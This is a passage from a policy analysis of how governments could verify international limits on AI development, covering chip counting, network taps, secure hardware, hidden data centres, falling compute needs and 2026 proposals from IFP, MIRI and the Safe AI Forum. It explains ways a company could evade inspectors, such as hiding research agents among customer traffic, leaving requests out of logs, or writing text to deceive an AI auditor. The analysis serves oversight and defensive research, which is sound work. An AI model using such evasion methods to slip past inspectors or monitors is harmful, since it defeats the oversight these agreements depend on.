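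| Counting chips on site, with cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether any leave | What the chips are doing | Could start almost at once, given access |
| Security features in chips | Which code and models ran | Activity on chips that someone has tampered with | Basic versions are on sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | The purpose of a permitted job | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
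| Power meters and other sensors | How hard chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training | Training disguised as inference | Could fit existing sites, but technical problems remain |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared job happened as stated | Jobs the company didn't declare | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know, including the purpose of the work | Small, loyal groups | Needs little preparation |
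| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Unknown | In use now, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The MIRI draft cites both of these studies and a third, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), for the claim that governments can monitor how chips are used. The three studies have overlapping authors. Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote the survey and the Oxford report, as well as the draft itself, and Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and the study of six layers. Their broad agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

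### Why secret internal use is the hardest case

Scher and Thiergart find that the capabilities of secret systems a developer uses only internally are harder to monitor than those of externally deployed systems. To learn about a secret system, a foreign government needs spies, leaks, whistleblowers or interviews. Scher and Thiergart also warn that two important uses of advanced AI, hacking and AI development, may be difficult to detect.

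A verifier who missed a small share of a company's computing could miss many AI research agents. In an example with invented figures, a company has 100,000 chips, each producing 1,000 tokens a second. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Together the chips produce 100 million tokens a second. One per cent of that, or 1 million tokens a second, could run 20,000 research agents day and night if each used 50 tokens a second.

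A verifier could count all 100,000 chips correctly, confirm that none was training a model, and still learn nothing about the AI agents doing research on them. An agent writing training code would use power much like a customer's agent writing code for a bank. For comparison, OpenAI had about 10,500 employees in July 2026, according to LinkedIn figures in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

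Twenty thousand agents might do less work than twenty thousand people, because some would repeat each other's mistakes and many would be waiting for experiments to finish. Experiments often involve training, which the verifier is more likely to notice. But the MIRI draft does not require monitoring of training runs below 10^22 operations, and some useful research, such as finding faults in training code, needs very little training.

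One per cent is also a cautious figure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports in its 2026 plan for managing automated AI research that leading companies now use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve customers. Development here includes training as well as the work of research agents, so the comparison doesn't give the agents' share. But it does mean a verifier can't assume that most of a company's chips are being used to serve customers.

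Compute accounting is unlikely to be precise enough to find the missing 1 per cent. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. This can happen innocently, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, but a dishonest company could give the same explanation for time its chips had spent on something else. Baker and colleagues outline ways to account for repeated calculations, but these would have to be very accurate to detect a 1 per cent discrepancy.

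One of the methods that Scher and Thiergart consider most promising against secret training would still let the agents work. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. A large training run could not spread efficiently across many pods, because it has to move enormous amounts of data between chips. The agents in the example need 1,000 chips, or about eight pods, but they could easily send code and results between pods because text needs far less capacity.

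To find the agents, the verifier has to know what the text is about, but it does not have to read all of it. If 1 per cent of the requests on a company's chips are secret research, a random sample of 300 requests has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one research request. Recognising it is harder, because a customer and the team training the next model might send identical requests to repair a data-processing program. The sample also has to come from a complete log. A company that wanted to cheat would leave the research requests out, and the verifier would again have to look for missing chip-hours.

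IFP describes a possible way to inspect such logs confidentially. Both sides would agree on an AI system that would read the records, report only whether the company had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory. The company might write text to deceive this system, and IFP expects inspectors and the methods of deceiving them to keep improving in response to each other. An embedded evaluator could ask employees what the agents were for, but a rival government might not believe the answer.

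The verifier would also need to know about every running copy of the model, since a perfect log of one copy would not show what another was doing elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Companies already want such security against thieves, but it would also have to stop their own staff from removing the weights, and foreign inspectors would have to be able to confirm that it works.

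### Secrets exposed by inspection

Re-running a job requires access to its code and often to the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart expect that by the time governments want such an agreement, the code and weights may be among their most sensitive information, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons. A government might reasonably prefer no agreement to one that let its rival see them.

Most of the proposed methods are meant to give the verifier an answer without revealing the information behind it. The trusted cluster reports only whether a result matched. In another design, a small secure processor sits beside each AI chip inside a sealed box and checks the chip's activity. Opening the box destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this design would take one or two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. They also recommend building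 AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors who visit one do not learn about the other.

These designs resolve the objection in principle, but few exist in a form that either government would trust. Nvidia's current security features are not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, and here the attacker could be the state that owns the building. Each government might also suspect the other of building a secret weakness into the equipment.

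Physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. For example, inspectors could live on site with limited contact with home, but this exposes more secrets and is harder to negotiate. IFP thinks a reliable agreement made today would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. In the near term, governments would therefore have to choose between weaker verification and a greater risk to their secrets.

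### Hidden sites

Even the best monitoring of known data centres does not cover one that nobody has reported. Satellites can spot the construction of a large data centre, but they are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might be effective if only data centres with more than 50,000 chips mattered. A site with 1,000 chips is far easier to hide. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would exceed the MIRI draft's upper limit on training in about a month, and in the illustrative example 1,000 chips were enough for 20,000 research agents.

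Both MIRI reports therefore recommend tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record new chips there and follow them to their destinations. US export controls already ease some of this tracking by limiting where the chips may go.

Existing chips are the harder problem because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption data, surprise inspections and intelligence. They reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse, and because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Their methods would probably find most of the chips, but it is much less certain that they would find all but a thousand.

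A company can also do its work in someone else's data centre. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips through a cloud service in Thailand. Inspectors who visited every data centre in China would have missed that training run. Verifying an agreement between only the United States and China would therefore require cooperation from the countries where their companies rent chips, even if those countries have no frontier developer.

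### Better algorithms that need fewer chips

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 81 over four years. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 four years from now, close to the level below which the MIRI draft requires no monitoring. IFP uses a broader measure of efficiency that may be improving at least tenfold a year, and at that rate an 81-fold gain would take less than two years.

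Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such discovery could make a monitoring system obsolete with little warning. If a company made the discovery using hidden research agents, foreign governments might not know.

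Governments could lower the thresholds as algorithms improved. This would work for a while, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is their main reason for restricting research as well. But the research ban is the hardest part of their draft to verify when AI does the research, because checking it requires knowing what the models are working on.

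Falling computing requirements are less of a problem for a short agreement. If efficiency triples each year, the computing power needed for the same result falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, so thresholds set with some margin would still be useful at the end. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the factor is about 3.2. Governments could therefore rely on chip counts much more to slow AI research for a few months than to stop it for decades.

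### Work on verification in 2026

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

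The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract signatories who disagree about the size of the risks. The statement is good evidence that many people who know how AI companies work want governments to have this option, but it doesn't show that the tools would work. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories, said the United States should start with more transparency at home, including about internal deployment.

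IFP turned the request into a plan with 23 recommendations. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead a verification consortium with the AI industry. The consortium would give researchers hardware to take apart and try to break, because a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. It would also coordinate construction of a pilot data centre to test whether the separate methods work together on real AI work at an acceptable cost.

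IFP says that none of the technologies it reviews is mature and that, by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It warns that without better methods, an agreement to control the pace of AI could in practice become an agreement to pause it. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off far more easily than that it is doing only permitted work.

An American consortium would have difficulty winning foreign trust. IFP acknowledges that US government involvement might make other governments less confident in the technology, but considers speed more important than international support at this stage. That may be right for early prototypes, but Chinese engineers would have to examine the design of any equipment installed in Chinese data centres, and it would be cheaper to involve them before the design was final.

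IFP also recommends that the United States use its talks with China to discuss guidelines for automated AI research and which verification methods each side might accept. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in late September that the talks had begun, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Governments should expect slow progress on models that no outsider has seen, since two American companies did not reach an agreement even on public ones.

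In the most recent paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. They sort the methods of checking into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They find that some methods are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

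Their emphasis on checkable claims is useful for internal deployment. "This company does not use unreleased models for AI research" is a clear promise, but an inspector would have to judge the purpose of every request to confirm it. Requiring the narrower claim that "every model running in this building has had its hash on file for at least 60 days" would allow some dangerous research and forbid some harmless work, but a secure chip could confirm the claim without revealing the model or what anyone asked it.

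IFP's proposed prize competition could test both kinds of claim before any government relied on them. Each team would run a small cluster under a mock agreement and win prizes for breaking it undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. IFP suggests agreements that allow inference but no training, or that allow one form of training only when it makes models safer, which it says may be impossible to verify even in principle. A mock agreement that let teams serve customers but forbade AI research would test the hardest problem in verifying internal deployment, because a team could cheat just by hiding a few research agents among its customers.
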